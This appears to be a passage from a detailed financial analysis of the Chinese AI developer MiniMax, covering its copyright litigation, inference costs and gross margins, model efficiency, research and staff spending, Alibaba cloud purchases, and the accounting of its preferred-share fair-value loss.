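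*AI Back in Court* (Kastner, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) reported in June that the case was moving towards discovery, in which each side must hand over evidence. According to Williams in *AI Litigation Tracker*, MiniMax has also made its own claims, arguing that the studios accepted Hailuo AI's terms of use when they tested the service before suing. It says they therefore either agreed to cover its losses or broke the contract. The studios deny that any contract exists, and Williams knows of no other copyright case that has raised the issue. The lawsuit was still on ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Map of Copyright Ltgn v. AI cs in United States* (2026), dated 31 August.

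The possible cost is hard to estimate. US law allows a court to award up to $150,000 for each work that a defendant wilfully infringes, or up to $15 million for every hundred works. MiniMax's gross profit for the first half of 2026 was $20.8 million. The studios also want the alleged infringement to stop, and a court order could restrict Hailuo AI in the United States. All of MiniMax's products earned $10.9 million there in the first nine months of 2025, so Hailuo AI's US sales in that period were no more than that.

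### No provision for intellectual property cases

As of 30 June 2026, MiniMax had not set aside any money for the Hollywood lawsuit because its directors said they could not predict the chance of winning or the amount of any damages. The lawsuit is not the only one, as some MiniMax subsidiaries face "several" intellectual property cases, according to a note to the interim results.

A provision is a cost that a company records before it has to pay. IFRS requires one when a payment is more likely than not and the company can estimate the amount reliably. The absence of a provision therefore doesn't mean MiniMax expects to win. If it later loses or settles, the entire cost could reduce a single period's profit.

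Elsewhere in the announcement, MiniMax states that "the Company" had no material contingent liabilities, which are possible obligations that depend on uncertain events. This seems to conflict with the note, which describes the cases under that heading. One possible explanation is that "the Company" means only the Cayman Islands parent, while the cases are against its subsidiaries. The distinction matters little to shareholders, because the group's accounts include the subsidiaries' losses.

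### Political restrictions

Foreign governments could also limit MiniMax's sales because it is Chinese. In early 2025 Australia banned the products of DeepSeek, another Chinese AI developer, from government devices, and Italy's data protection authority ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italian users' data. A ban on government devices would probably have little effect on MiniMax's sales, since most of its app users are private individuals. Removal from US app stores or a ban on business use would be much more damaging.

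Disputes with US developers may add to the pressure for such measures. In February 2026 Anthropic, the US developer of the Claude models, accused MiniMax of distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs.

MiniMax earned about a fifth of its revenue in the United States in the first nine months of 2025, but that share may understate its exposure to US policy. MiniMax also reaches customers in other countries through US companies such as Apple, whose App Store carries Hailuo AI, and OpenRouter. If US rules stopped those companies from distributing its products, MiniMax could lose sales in other countries too.

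## The cost of running the models

MiniMax's cost of sales was $59.0 million in 2025, up 120.1% from $26.8 million in 2024. Revenue grew faster, so the gross margin rose from 12.2% to 25.4%. In the first half of 2026, cost of sales was $95.8 million and the gross margin was 17.9%, down from 34% in the previous half-year. This fall is surprising because most revenue now came from the Open Platform, which had been far more profitable than the apps.

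### From a request to a cost

When someone writes to an AI character in Talkie, the app sends the message and the earlier conversation to a MiniMax model, which runs on computers the company rents from a cloud provider. MiniMax pays for this inference even if the user pays nothing. API requests are handled the same way but come from customers' software. If a user buys a membership through an app store, the store also keeps a commission.

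According to the finance chapter of MiniMax's draft prospectus, inference cost $38.0 million in January to September 2025, or 92.7% of cost of sales. Commissions were $2.4 million, or 5.8%, and the rest was staff pay. That works out to 71 cents of inference costs per dollar of revenue, down from 94 cents a year earlier. Commissions fell from about 16% of membership and credit revenue to 9%. App stores commonly charge 15% to 30%, so many customers probably paid in other ways, such as on Hailuo AI's website.

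Alibaba, MiniMax's largest outside shareholder, is also one of its cloud providers. MiniMax's purchases from Alibaba's cloud business were $10.0 million in 2024, $75.9 million in 2025 and $75.6 million in the first half of 2026, according to its shareholder circular *Proposed Revision of Existing Annual Caps for Continuing Connected Transactions* (2026). These amounts include training, so they are not directly comparable with cost of sales. MiniMax says it pays Alibaba's standard rates and that other providers charge similar prices, so there is no sign that a special discount supports its margin.

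If a company rents chips by the hour, its cost per token depends on how many tokens each chip produces in that hour. *MiniMax-M1* (2025), the technical report on MiniMax's June 2025 text model, puts the cost of renting 512 chips for three weeks at $534,700, or about $2.07 per chip per hour. At that price, a chip producing 1,000 tokens per second (an illustrative speed) would cost 58 cents per million tokens. That cost would halve if the chip ran twice as fast and double if it sat idle half the time.

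### How inference gets cheaper

MiniMax's text models save computation by using only some of their parameters for each token. In this design, called *mixture of experts*, most of the parameters sit in separate groups ("experts"), and a small routing component picks a few of them for each token. M1 has 456 billion parameters and uses 45.9 billion for each token. M2 has 229.9 billion and uses 9.8 billion, about a fifth as many as M1, according to *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026). M2 picks 8 of 256 experts in each layer. It still has to keep all its parameters in memory, so the cost probably falls by less than the computation does.

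Using many small experts can also improve quality. MiniMax's researchers compared two test models that each had 17.8 billion parameters and used 2 billion per token. One used 2 of its 32 experts for each token, and the other used 8 of its 128 smaller ones. The second scored 24.1 on a set of mathematics problems, and the first scored 19.6.

The computation needed for long texts depends heavily on *attention*, the part of a model that relates each token to the ones before it. Standard "full" attention compares each token with every earlier one, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples this part of the work. M1 uses lightning attention in seven of every eight layers, where the work grows roughly in line with the length of the text. MiniMax estimates that M1 needs about 25% as much computation as DeepSeek's R1 to generate 100,000 tokens. This estimate is a theoretical count of arithmetic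 operations, not a measurement of time or money.

M2 went back to full attention. Models with the mixed design had matched full attention on standard tests, but at a larger scale they did worse on questions that require several steps of reasoning. The researchers also tried a design in which some layers attend only to recent text. On a test of finding common words, it matched full attention at 32,000 tokens with a score of 99, but at 128,000 tokens it scored 72 to full attention's 90.

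The software for more efficient kinds of attention was also less mature. It lacked built-in support for *prefix caching*, which lets a system reuse its work on text it has already processed. Agents often send the same long instructions many times, so lacking this feature could cancel out some of the saving.

M2 reduces costs in other ways. Three small modules draft the next few tokens, and the main model checks them all in one pass, which speeds up the output without lowering its quality. The M2 report does not give the size of the speedup. The 48 "heads" in M2's attention layers also share stored data about earlier text, which takes a sixth of the memory it would if each head kept its own. SemiAnalysis' *MiniMax M2.5 / M2.7* says that the later M2 models use an 8-bit number format, which takes half the memory of the common 16-bit one.

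With M3, MiniMax returned to a kind of attention that needs less computation, comparing each token with only selected parts of the earlier text. On long texts, this cuts the computation per token to about a twentieth of what conventional designs need, according to 智东西's *“智能vs成本”这道送命题，被MiniMax破解了？*. The saving would be much smaller on a short chat message, where attention accounts for little of the computation.

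### Why the margin rose in 2025

In its annual report, MiniMax attributes its higher 2025 margin to better model and system efficiency and to "optimization of infrastructure allocation", which probably means making better use of its rented computers. It gives no measurements of either.

The technical reports don't supply this missing information. They give parameter and operation counts for text models, while cost of sales covers the dollar cost of all the company's models, including those for video and speech, and of any idle computers. M2 came out in October 2025, too late to affect most of the year's costs. The prospectus figures for each business are more useful.

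| Gross margin | 2023 | 2024 | Jan–Sep 2024 | Jan–Sep 2025 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| AI-native products | −380.2% | −8.1% | −23.5% | 4.7% |
| Open Platform and enterprise services | 75.1% | 63.2% | 62.3% | 69.4% |
| Total | −24.7% | 12.2% | 2.6% | 23.3% |

The platform's share of revenue rose slightly in 2025. If each business had kept its 2024 margin, this shift alone would have raised the total margin to 15.3%, which is about 3 of the 13 percentage points gained. The rest came from higher margins within the businesses, mainly the apps.

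However, the apps' cost of sales per monthly user rose from about $1.14 in the first nine months of 2024 to $1.31 in the same period of 2025. Revenue per monthly user rose faster, from 93 cents to $1.38. MiniMax may still have become more efficient, because generating a video takes far more computation than answering a chat message, and its video app, Hailuo AI, earned nothing until late 2024. But higher user spending was at least as important to the apps' margin, and the company doesn't mention it in its explanation.

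The platform's margin is higher partly because API customers generally pay for what they use, while most Talkie/Xingye users pay nothing. Some platform revenue also comes from licences, which cost MiniMax little or nothing in inference, so the margin on API calls alone was probably below the platform's overall 69.4%.

### Margin by quarter

The annual margin hides large swings. The quarterly figures below come from subtracting published totals, as with quarterly revenue.

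| $ million | Revenue | Cost of sales | Gross profit | Gross margin |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| October–December 2024 (calculated) | 11.1 | 7.8 | 3.2 | 29.2% |
| January–June 2025 | 30.4 | 26.7 | 3.7 | 12.1% |
| July–September 2025 (calculated) | 23.0 | 14.2 | 8.8 | 38.2% |
| October–December 2025 (calculated) | 25.6 | 18.0 | 7.6 | 29.7% |
| January–June 2026 | 116.6 | 95.8 | 20.8 | 17.9% |

In the third quarter of 2025, revenue was 51% above the quarterly average for the first half, but cost of sales was only 6% higher. MiniMax does not explain the difference. Research and development expenses fell that quarter, so there is no sign that the company moved some costs from inference to training.

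The third-quarter margin is also sensitive to small errors because it depends on the unaudited first-half figures. Moving $1 million of costs between the first half and the third quarter would change the third-quarter margin by about four percentage points. The margin for the second half as a whole, 33.7%, would change by only two points.

### Why the margin fell in 2026

In its interim results, MiniMax compares the 17.9% margin with 12.1% a year earlier and credits "improving infrastructure efficiency". It doesn't mention in that explanation that the platform's share of revenue had risen from 30% to 63%, which should have raised the margin much more. If both businesses had kept the margins they had from January to September 2025, the overall margin would have been 45.7% and gross profit $32.5 million higher.

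The same calculation gives 31.3% for the last quarter of 2025, close to the actual 29.7%. The earlier margins therefore still fit the total then, and the large gap appeared only in 2026.

MiniMax has not published separate margins for the two businesses in 2026, but the overall margin of 17.9% limits what they could have been. The table lists several possible app margins and the platform margin that each would require.

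| App margin | Platform margin needed (calculated) |
|---|---:|
| −71.5% | 69.4%, as in Jan–Sep 2025 |
| −23.5%, as in Jan–Sep 2024 | 41.7% |
| 4.7%, as in Jan–Sep 2025 | 25.5% |
| 20% | 16.6% |

The platform's margin almost certainly fell sharply. For it to have held steady, MiniMax would have had to spend about $73 million on apps that earned $42.6 million, and nothing in the interim results suggests such a collapse in the apps' margin. Even if the apps had returned to their heavy losses of 2024, the platform's margin would have dropped by more than 25 percentage points. Several causes could have contributed to the fall.

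#### Price cuts

TMTPost's *MiniMax 的中报魔术* (2026), a commentary on the half-year results, argues that MiniMax must have used low prices to grow. Its main example is M3, which went on sale on 1 June at twice the API price of the previous model, M2.7. About a week later, MiniMax permanently halved the price. This explains why Caixin reported a steep price rise in June and Caijing reported an unchanged price in August.

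The M3 price cut is weak evidence, though, because it only brought the price back to M2.7's level and affected less than a month of the half-year. If M3 cost more to run than M2.7, selling it at the same price would have reduced the margin, but MiniMax has not published either model's running cost.

The growth in token use is better evidence. By the rough estimate from ARR and token use, the platform earned about half as much per token in the summer as at the start of the year. That would reduce the margin if the cost per token fell more slowly. But the estimate extends past the end of June, and the drop could come from lower list prices, a shift towards cheaper kinds of use, or both.

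#### Subscriptions and licences

MiniMax charges a fixed fee for its Token Plan subscriptions, so it earns less per token when customers use more of their allowance. Programmers who run agents all day are likely to use much of theirs. TMTPost reports that the cheapest subscription is 49 yuan, or about $7.

Based on the interim results, the Token Plan could have brought in about $9.5 million in the first half of 2026. MiniMax recorded $34.1 million of revenue over time in that period, as it does with memberships, and the rest at a single point in time, as it does with API calls. In the first half of 2025, revenue recorded over time equaled 58% of app revenue, about the same as memberships' share. At that ratio, memberships would have brought in $24.6 million of the $34.1 million, and the remainder could have come from the Token Plan.

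If the plan earned $9.5 million and other margins stayed the same, each dollar of subscription revenue would have had to cost MiniMax about $3.70 to explain the whole fall. That is possible for a heavily discounted plan, but the figure seems too high for the plan to be the only cause. The plan could also be much larger than $9.5 million if MiniMax records the revenue as customers use their tokens.

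A smaller share of licences could also have lowered the platform's margin, without any change in price. Suppose licences made up half of platform revenue in January to September 2025 and cost nothing to serve. The margin on the other half, the API calls, would then have been only 39%. If nearly all the later growth came from API calls, the platform's margin would have fallen towards that level. MiniMax does not publish the real split, so this is only an illustration, but API use grew faster, so some effect of this kind is likely.

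#### New capacity

MiniMax may also have rented computers before it had enough customers to keep them busy. In its August circular, the company cites "surging demand" for inference as one reason to raise the 2026 limit on its purchases from Alibaba's cloud business from $115 million to $300 million. It also owed suppliers $170.1 million at the end of June, up from $57.7 million six months earlier. *MiniMax上半年收入同比暴增283%，开放平台成第一大收入来源，经调整净亏损扩大111.2%* suggests that rising cloud and infrastructure costs may be behind the increase. These figures show that MiniMax was buying more, but not how much of the capacity was idle.

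The equipment MiniMax owns had little effect on its margin. The value of its property and equipment rose from $1.6 million to $74.9 million in six months, but depreciation, the part of the purchase price counted as a cost in each period, was only $2.3 million. Even if all the depreciation belonged in cost of sales, it would have lowered the margin by two percentage points. The effect could be larger in the second half of 2026, when the equipment will have been in use for longer.

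#### The split between inference and training

MiniMax uses a shared system for training and inference, so it has to divide some of its computing costs between cost of sales and research. The division is not obvious. In reinforcement learning, for example, a model generates many answers and learns from their scores. 智东西 points out that generating those answers is inference, even though its purpose is to train the model.

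A change in the split is the least well supported of the possible causes. No source reports one, and MiniMax states that it kept the accounting policies of its 2025 accounts, apart from amended standards with no material effect. But even a small change could have a large effect on the gross margin, because the missing $32.5 million of gross profit equals only about 11% of research and development expenses in the first half of 2026. Lower revenue per token has the most support, although the sources do not show how much of the decrease came from subscriptions.

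### Plans to cut costs further

The half-year margin was also far below the 29.5% that Morgan Stanley had forecast, according to TMTPost. MiniMax expects the margin to improve. 虎嗅网's *不等超级应用了，MiniMax改卖Token* (2026) reports that Yan Junjie said on the August results call that MiniMax's text models now produced three times as much output per unit of computing power as they had just over two months earlier. Most of that gain must have come after the end of June, so it had little effect on the half-year figures.

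MiniMax aims to bring the inference cost of its next model, M3.1, to about a third of what M3's was at launch. Tripling the output of the same computers cuts the cost per token by two thirds, so if Yan's figure applies to M3, MiniMax may have nearly reached the target before releasing M3.1. It would then only need to keep that gain in the new model. Yicai reported that the company would also soon start using a large cluster of Chinese-made chips, but gave no figures for their cost.

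Yan said MiniMax would use part of the saving to cut prices and part to raise its margin. At a margin of 17.9%, the cost of sales is about 82 cents per dollar of revenue. If that cost fell by two thirds, to 27 cents, MiniMax could halve its prices and still have a margin of 45%. Cutting prices by two thirds would keep the margin at 17.9%. The real effect would be smaller, because this calculation treats all cost of sales as text inference.

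Management's forecast is more cautious. According to TMTPost, it expects the margin to be higher in the second half of 2026 than in the first, but still below the roughly 33.5% of a year earlier. MiniMax therefore seems to expect either that it will pass on much of the saving to customers through lower prices, or that much of it will come too late to affect the 2026 accounts.

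## Spending on training, staff and marketing

MiniMax spent $252.8 million on research and development in 2025, up 33.8% from $189.0 million in 2024. This was more than three times its 2025 revenue. Marketing costs fell by $35.1 million, which helped keep the adjusted net loss almost unchanged. In the first half of 2026, the company spent $296.9 million on research and development, more than in all of 2025, and its adjusted net loss more than doubled from a year earlier.

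### Where the research money goes

Cloud computing for training made up 79.0% of MiniMax's research and development expenses in January to September 2025, according to the draft prospectus, which works out to about $142 million. Staff pay made up 15.8%. The notes to the company's annual report give a simpler split for the full year.

| $ million | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Research costs other than staff and depreciation | 143.8 | 194.2 |
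| Research staff and depreciation (calculated) | 45.2 | 58.6 |
| Total | 189.0 | 252.8 |

Training accounts for nearly all of the first row. The finance chapter of MiniMax's draft prospectus gives 2024 training costs as 460.8% of revenue, which is about $141 million. If training's share of the first row was the same in 2025, it cost about $190 million that year. MiniMax says research spending rose mainly because it trained and updated its models more often. The notes support this, as the first row accounts for 79% of the increase.

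Staff and depreciation made up 23% of research spending for the full year, compared with 15.8% for staff alone in the first nine months, according to the prospectus. Depreciation was less than $3 million across the whole company, so it explains little of the gap. If both documents define staff pay the same way, research staff cost about as much in the fourth quarter as in the previous nine months. A late rise in share-based pay could explain part of that, but the prospectus may also count some staff costs under another heading.

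### Renting computers instead of buying them

Renting affects when training costs appear in the accounts. Suppose a company needs servers that cost $100 million and last four years. If it buys them, it pays $100 million at the start but records $25 million of depreciation a year. If it rents similar servers for an illustrative $35 million a year, it pays and records $35 million each year. A company that is quickly buying more servers can therefore report expenses far below its cash spending, while MiniMax, which rents, reports training expenses close to what it currently pays for computing.

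MiniMax owned almost no computing equipment at the end of 2025. Its property and equipment consisted entirely of office equipment and improvements to rented offices. Its leases covered only buildings, so it evidently accounts for its cloud contracts as services rather than leases.

MiniMax also records the cost of a model immediately, even if it will sell access to that model for years. IFRS requires companies to treat some development costs as an asset and spread them over later years, but only if they can show, among other things, that the product is feasible and will bring in money. MiniMax treated none of its development costs this way in 2024 or 2025. M2.5, for example, came out in February 2026, so much of its training cost probably fell in 2025, before it earned anything.

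MiniMax began to own more equipment in 2026. It held $74.9 million of property and equipment at the end of June, which probably includes servers, although its interim results do not itemise these assets. If MiniMax writes them off over three to five years, as it does office equipment, they would add $15 million to $25 million a year to expenses. Its prepayments, receivables and other such assets also rose from $17.2 million to $266.2 million in six months. Some of that may be advance payment for computing, but the results give no breakdown.

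### Staff pay and share options

MiniMax's staff costs, including those outside research, rose from $54.6 million in 2024 to $84.3 million in 2025. More than half of the increase came from share-based pay, which rose from $6.8 million to $24.0 million. Excluding share-based pay, staff costs rose by 26% to $60.3 million, or about $145,000 for each of the 415 employees at the end of the year.

The share-based pay consists of options, which let employees buy shares later at a fixed price of 80 US cents or less per share, compared with about $21 for investors in the listing. MiniMax estimates the value of each option when granting it and records the cost over the period in which the employee earns it, often four to six years.

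At the end of 2025, MiniMax had yet to record at least $135 million of the cost of the options it granted that year. It granted options worth about $159 million in 2025, up from $25 million in 2024, based on the number granted and their average estimated value. Its 2025 expense for all options, including those granted in earlier years, was only $24.0 million. MiniMax will not have to record some of the remaining cost if employees leave before earning their options.

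In the first half of 2026, total staff costs were $68.9 million, up from $35.9 million a year earlier. Share-based pay accounted for about two thirds of the increase. The company had 568 full-time employees at the end of June.

### Lower marketing costs

Selling and distribution expenses fell 40.3%, from $87.0 million in 2024 to $51.9 million in 2025. MiniMax spent $2.85 on them for every dollar of revenue in 2024 and 66 cents in 2025. The company says it needed less promotion because its apps grew mainly through referrals and users who found them without advertising.

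The user figures fit this explanation. The apps' average monthly users rose from 19.1 million in 2024 to 27.6 million in January to September 2025, and the number of paying users nearly tripled. But some of the 2025 users probably first came through the heavy advertising of 2024. To separate these users from the others, MiniMax would need to publish how many new users came from paid promotion each year and how long they stayed.

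Marketing costs were $27.0 million in the first half of 2026, down 17.9% from a year earlier. MiniMax again attributes the fall to growth without paid promotion. However, marketing costs had risen 42% from a calculated $19.1 million in the second half of 2025, though revenue rose much faster.

### Higher administrative costs

Administrative expenses rose by 155.9%, from $14.4 million to $36.8 million, almost the same rate as revenue. MiniMax attributes the increase to more staff, share-based pay for administrative employees and the cost of preparing for its listing. The listing cost $6.9 million, or 31% of the increase, and without it administrative expenses would still have more than doubled.

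Staff outside research appear to have been a large part of the rest. Subtracting research staff costs from the total staff costs in the notes leaves roughly $10 million in 2024 and $27 million in 2025. These figures are approximate because the notes combine research staff costs with depreciation. The figures also include some marketing and customer service staff.

In the first half of 2026, administrative expenses doubled again, from $14.8 million to $30.2 million. MiniMax attributes the increase to more management staff, share-based pay and fees to outside professional firms. Listing expenses were still $5.7 million, even though the company listed in January.

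### Did research become more efficient?

MiniMax says in its annual report that research spending grew much more slowly than revenue, "demonstrating our improved research and development efficiency", and makes the same argument in its interim results. Calculated as a share of revenue, research spending fell from 619% in 2024 to 320% in 2025, and from 409% in the first half of 2025 to 255% in the first half of 2026.

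The ratio of research spending to revenue can fall even if a company's research becomes no more efficient. Training a model costs the same whether a thousand people or a million later use it. If MiniMax spent $100 million on identical training in two successive years while its revenue doubled, the ratio would halve. A falling ratio still shows that the company is spreading its research costs over more sales, which it must do to become profitable.

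In dollar terms, research spending grew more than revenue. It rose by $63.8 million in 2025, while revenue rose by $48.5 million. In the first half of 2026, research spending rose by $172.5 million from a year earlier, about twice the $86.1 million increase in revenue.

The growth rates are also much closer when the first half of 2026 is compared with the second half of 2025. Research spending grew by 131% and revenue by 140%, so research spending was 255% of revenue, down only slightly from 264%.

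MiniMax makes a similar argument about training alone in the finance chapter of its draft prospectus. Training costs fell from 530.0% of revenue in the first nine months of 2024 to 266.5% in the same period of 2025, which the company attributes to better training efficiency and infrastructure that can support more business. But in dollars they rose 38%, from about $103 million to $142 million.

A fairer test would allow for the delay between research and sales, so the table compares each half-year's research spending with revenue and gross profit in the following half-year. The six-month delay is an assumption, and all the ratios are calculated.

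| Research spending | Revenue in the next half-year, per dollar of research | Gross profit in the next half-year, per dollar of research |
|---|---:|---:|
| January–June 2025: $124.3 million | 39 cents | 13 cents |
| July–December 2025: $128.4 million | 91 cents | 16 cents |

MiniMax does very well on this test when measured by revenue. Gross profit is the better measure because it is the money left for research after the cost of serving customers, and it improved only slightly. Neither ratio isolates the effect of research, since sales also depend on prices, marketing and overall demand for AI.

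MiniMax could show directly that its research had become more efficient by showing that it needed less computation to train a model of a given quality. For example, it could publish the chip-hours it used to reach the same score on the same tests with two successive models. Chip-hours would be a better measure than dollars, because a fall in rental prices would make training cheaper even if MiniMax's methods had not improved. The count would need to include failed experiments, which can use a lot of computing.

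MiniMax may well have become better at research, but its accounts do not show this, and it has published little other evidence. The $534,700 cost it reports for M1 covers only one stage of training, reinforcement learning, and equals about 0.4% of research spending in the first half of 2025. The company also reports that M2.5 was 37% more efficient than M2.1 at coding, but this figure seems to measure how quickly the finished model completes tasks rather than how much it cost to train.

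### Why the adjusted loss barely changed in 2025

The adjusted net loss rose by only $6.6 million in 2025, but individual costs changed by much more. The table starts with the 2024 loss and adds or subtracts each change, with a plus sign for anything that increased the loss. The changes are calculated from the annual report and interim results, and the columns may not add up because of rounding.

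| $ million | 2024 to 2025 | First half of 2025 to first half of 2026 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Adjusted net loss in the earlier period | 244.2 | 138.7 |
| Research and development | +63.8 | +172.5 |
| Administration | +22.4 | +15.4 |
| Selling and distribution | −35.1 | −5.9 |
| Gross profit | −16.3 | −17.1 |
| Other income | −4.2 | +12.3 |
| Finance costs and write-downs | +0.1 | +1.4 |
| Increase in excluded share-based pay and listing expenses | −24.1 | −24.4 |
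| Adjusted net loss in the later period | 250.9 | 293.0 |

In 2025, lower marketing costs and higher gross profit together offset $51.4 million, or 81%, of the increase in research spending. The marketing cuts contributed more than twice as much as the growth in gross profit, so they were the main reason the adjusted loss stayed stable.

Share-based pay and listing expenses contributed to the increases in research and administration costs, but MiniMax excludes them from its adjusted loss. With them included, the loss before fair value changes would have risen by $30.7 million instead of $6.6 million.

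In the first half of 2026, lower marketing spending and higher gross profit offset only 13% of the increase in research spending. MiniMax's other income also fell, mainly because it kept less money in bank investment products. Further marketing cuts could do little to close the gap, because marketing spending in that half-year equaled only 9% of research spending.

### Cloud suppliers and Alibaba

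MiniMax's five largest suppliers accounted for 57.5% of its purchases in 2025, almost the same share as in 2024. The largest supplied 23.3%. Alibaba was one of the five and probably the largest, since MiniMax bought $75.9 million of services from it. That was about 24% of the estimated $313 million the company spent on outside goods and services (cost of sales and operating expenses minus staff costs and depreciation).

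A year earlier, Alibaba's share was about 4% by the same method, while MiniMax's largest supplier had 28.0%. MiniMax was therefore able to shift a large part of its spending to another supplier within a year. That makes it less dependent on any one company, although it still needs several large suppliers with enough suitable chips.

MiniMax also owed Alibaba $29.0 million at the end of 2025, half of all its unpaid supplier bills. Its suppliers normally give it 30 to 90 days to pay, so much of the year's spending with Alibaba probably came in the last few months.

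#### New limits on purchases

MiniMax buys cloud services from Alibaba Cloud Computing Ltd. under an agreement that runs until the end of 2028. According to its August 2026 shareholder circular, MiniMax needs them for training, inference, data centre operations and security. Alibaba still owned 11.4% of MiniMax after MiniMax issued new shares in July. Hong Kong's listing rules therefore require annual limits on the purchases, and independent shareholders must approve any large increase.

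| Limit on cloud purchases, $ million | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Original | 115 | 125 | 135 |
| Proposed in August 2026 | 300 | 400 | 500 |

MiniMax had used 65.7% of the original 2026 limit by the end of June. It proposed the higher limits less than eight months after signing the agreement and called a shareholder vote for 15 September. Alibaba could not vote on the higher limits, and its executive on MiniMax's board abstained when the directors considered them. The limits do not commit MiniMax to spending the full amounts.

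The 2026 limit depends largely on money MiniMax raised in July. The company plans to spend about $1.62 billion of it on computing infrastructure and model research by the end of 2027, or $92.6 million a month. Gram Capital, the financial adviser MiniMax hired to assess the proposal for independent shareholders, assumed 30% of this spending would go to Alibaba. That comes to about $153 million over five and a half months. First-half purchases were $75.6 million, and adding twice that amount gives a total of $304 million, close to the proposed limit.

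The 30% figure is Alibaba's 2025 sales to MiniMax divided by MiniMax's research spending. It is rough because those sales also include inference, which is not research. The same ratio was 25% in the first half of 2026, which would reduce the estimate to about $279 million. For 2027 and 2028, MiniMax based the increases on the 33.8% growth of research spending in 2025. That growth had since reached 138.8%, so the later limits could again be too low.

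Alibaba is both a shareholder in MiniMax and a supplier to it, which raises the question of whether MiniMax pays a fair price. Gram Capital compared three randomly chosen purchases from Alibaba with six similar ones from other suppliers and found Alibaba's prices no less favourable to MiniMax. This is evidence against overcharging, but the sample is small. MiniMax also says it compares Alibaba's prices with those of at least two other suppliers before a new purchase and reviews them every six months.

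Alibaba buys model access from MiniMax too, but spent only $0.5 million on it in the first half of 2026. MiniMax proposed raising the limit on these sales from $0.65 million to $7.5 million for 2026, and to $33 million by 2028. The 2026 estimate assumes sales will grow by an average of 93% a month in the second half of the year. Gram Capital considered this reasonable because income from business customers had risen by 80% to 90% after a model launch in 2025. But that was a single increase, measured over the two months after the launch, while growth of 93% every month would multiply monthly sales about 27 times between July and December.

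## Why the loss appears as both $1.87 billion and $251 million

The fair value loss of $1,589.9 million arose almost entirely because MiniMax's convertible redeemable preferred shares, which counted as debt until the listing, became far more valuable in 2025. The adjusted net loss of $250.9 million excludes this charge, so it is the better guide to what the business costs to run. It still makes the business look better than it is, because it excludes share-based pay and includes $40.4 million of other income, mostly from investing spare cash.

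### How a higher valuation becomes a loss

Suppose an investor pays a start-up $10 million for preferred shares that can turn into 10% of the company. A year later the whole company is worth $300 million, making the investor's stake worth $30 million. The start-up has spent nothing in the meantime. When it lists on a stock exchange, the preferred shares become ordinary shares. The last column shows equity, which is what the company owns minus what it owes.

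| $ million (invented example) | Cash | Preferred shares, counted as debt | Equity |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| After the investment | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| After the company's value triples | 10 | 30 | −20 |
| After the shares become ordinary shares | 10 | 0 | 10 |

In the second row, the start-up reports a loss of $20 million, although its cash has not changed. The company is worth more because of its technology and prospects. Accounting rules require it to record the investor's larger claim but do not let it list most of that value as an asset, so the increase appears as a loss. The accounts also leave out the gain in the value of the founders' ordinary shares.

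Under IFRS, a share is generally a liability rather than equity if its holder can make the company buy it back, or can exchange it for a number of ordinary shares that is not fixed in advance. MiniMax's investors had a right to redeem their shares and a right to convert them at any time. MiniMax says in its annual report that the redemption rights were suspended just before it first applied to list, so the conversion right was evidently why the shares were still liabilities at the end of 2025. The company judged that this right did not qualify as equity, but does not explain why.

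MiniMax chose to carry each preferred share as a whole at fair value. It could instead have split each share into a loan and an option to convert, and valued the two separately. That would probably also have produced a large loss, because the option gains value when the company does.

US accounting rules instead put many redeemable shares in "temporary equity", a category between debt and equity. According to *9.5 Measurement*, a section of Deloitte's guidance on these rules, a company need not adjust the recorded amount if the shares are unlikely to become redeemable. A US company with similar shares might therefore have reported no such loss.

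### A $1.28 billion increase in three months

The table tracks MiniMax's preferred shares from the end of 2022, based on the annual report and the finance chapter of the draft prospectus. The last two rows are calculated from the balances at the end of September, November and December 2025.

| $ million | Opening liability | New shares sold | Increase in value | Closing liability |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
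| 2023 | 145.2 | 307.0 | 176.8 | 629.0 |
| 2024 | 629.0 | 739.6 | 213.4 | 1,581.9 |
| January–September 2025 | 1,581.9 | 426.3 | 313.0 | 2,321.2 |
| October–November 2025 | 2,321.2 | – | 770.5 | 3,091.7 |
| December 2025 | 3,091.7 | – | 505.9 | 3,597.6 |

Only the new shares brought in cash. The increases in value were recorded as losses in the income statement. They came to $1,589.4 million in 2025, with 80% of that in the last quarter. December alone added more than twice as much as all of 2024. The remaining $0.5 million of the 2025 fair value loss came from convertible bonds that MiniMax bought back in May 2025.

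The average value of a MiniMax preferred share rose by 55% between September and November, from $13.54 to $20.99. In the draft prospectus, MiniMax attributes the increase mainly to its "enhanced operating performance" and business prospects. Sales don't support much of that explanation, because fourth-quarter revenue was only 11% higher than third-quarter revenue. The approaching listing, and the price investors seemed willing to pay in it, probably mattered much more.

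### How MiniMax valued the shares

The preferred shares had no market price, so MiniMax had to estimate one. It used the back-solve method, which works backwards from the price in a recent share sale. As *Backsolve Valuation Method* (2024) explains, the valuer tries different values for the whole company until an option-pricing model (a formula for what a right to a future payment is worth) gives the price investors paid. The model can then divide the company's value among its other classes of shares.

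The table compares what each group of investors paid for its shares, according to the company history in MiniMax's draft prospectus, with the later value of those shares. The later value is the liability for each series divided by its number of shares.

| Series and year of last purchase agreement | Price paid | Value at end of 2024 | Value at end of 2025 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Angel, 2021 | $1.69 | $9.50 | $20.99 |
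| Pre-A, 2022 | $4.22 | $9.86 | $20.99 |
| A, 2023 | $6.91 | $10.37 | $20.99 |
| A+, 2023 | $8.81 | $10.95 | $20.99 |
| Pre-B, 2024 | $10.46 | $11.99 | $20.99 |
| Pre-B+, 2024 | $12.28 | $13.06 | $20.99 |
| Pre-B++, 2025 | $15.14 | – | $20.99 |

At the end of 2024, the newer preferred shares were worth more than the older ones, probably because of their liquidation preferences. These give investors priority over ordinary shareholders if a company is sold or wound up. They usually protect the amount each investor paid, so they are worth more on shares bought at a higher price. A listing would end these rights and turn every preferred share into one ordinary share. At the end of 2025, with the listing nine days away, all seven series had the same value.

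That value closely matches the listing price. Pandaily's *MiniMax Launches IPO, Set to List on HKEX on January 9* (2025) gives the price range as $19.39 to $21.19 a share, and MiniMax eventually charged the top of that range, HK$165. MiniMax applied a 1% discount because holders could not yet sell their shares on the market. Taking 1% off $21.19 gives $20.98. The annual report does not print this calculation, but it shows that changing the assumed interest rate or volatility would have made no difference to the year-end value, as one would expect if the value came almost directly from the offer price.

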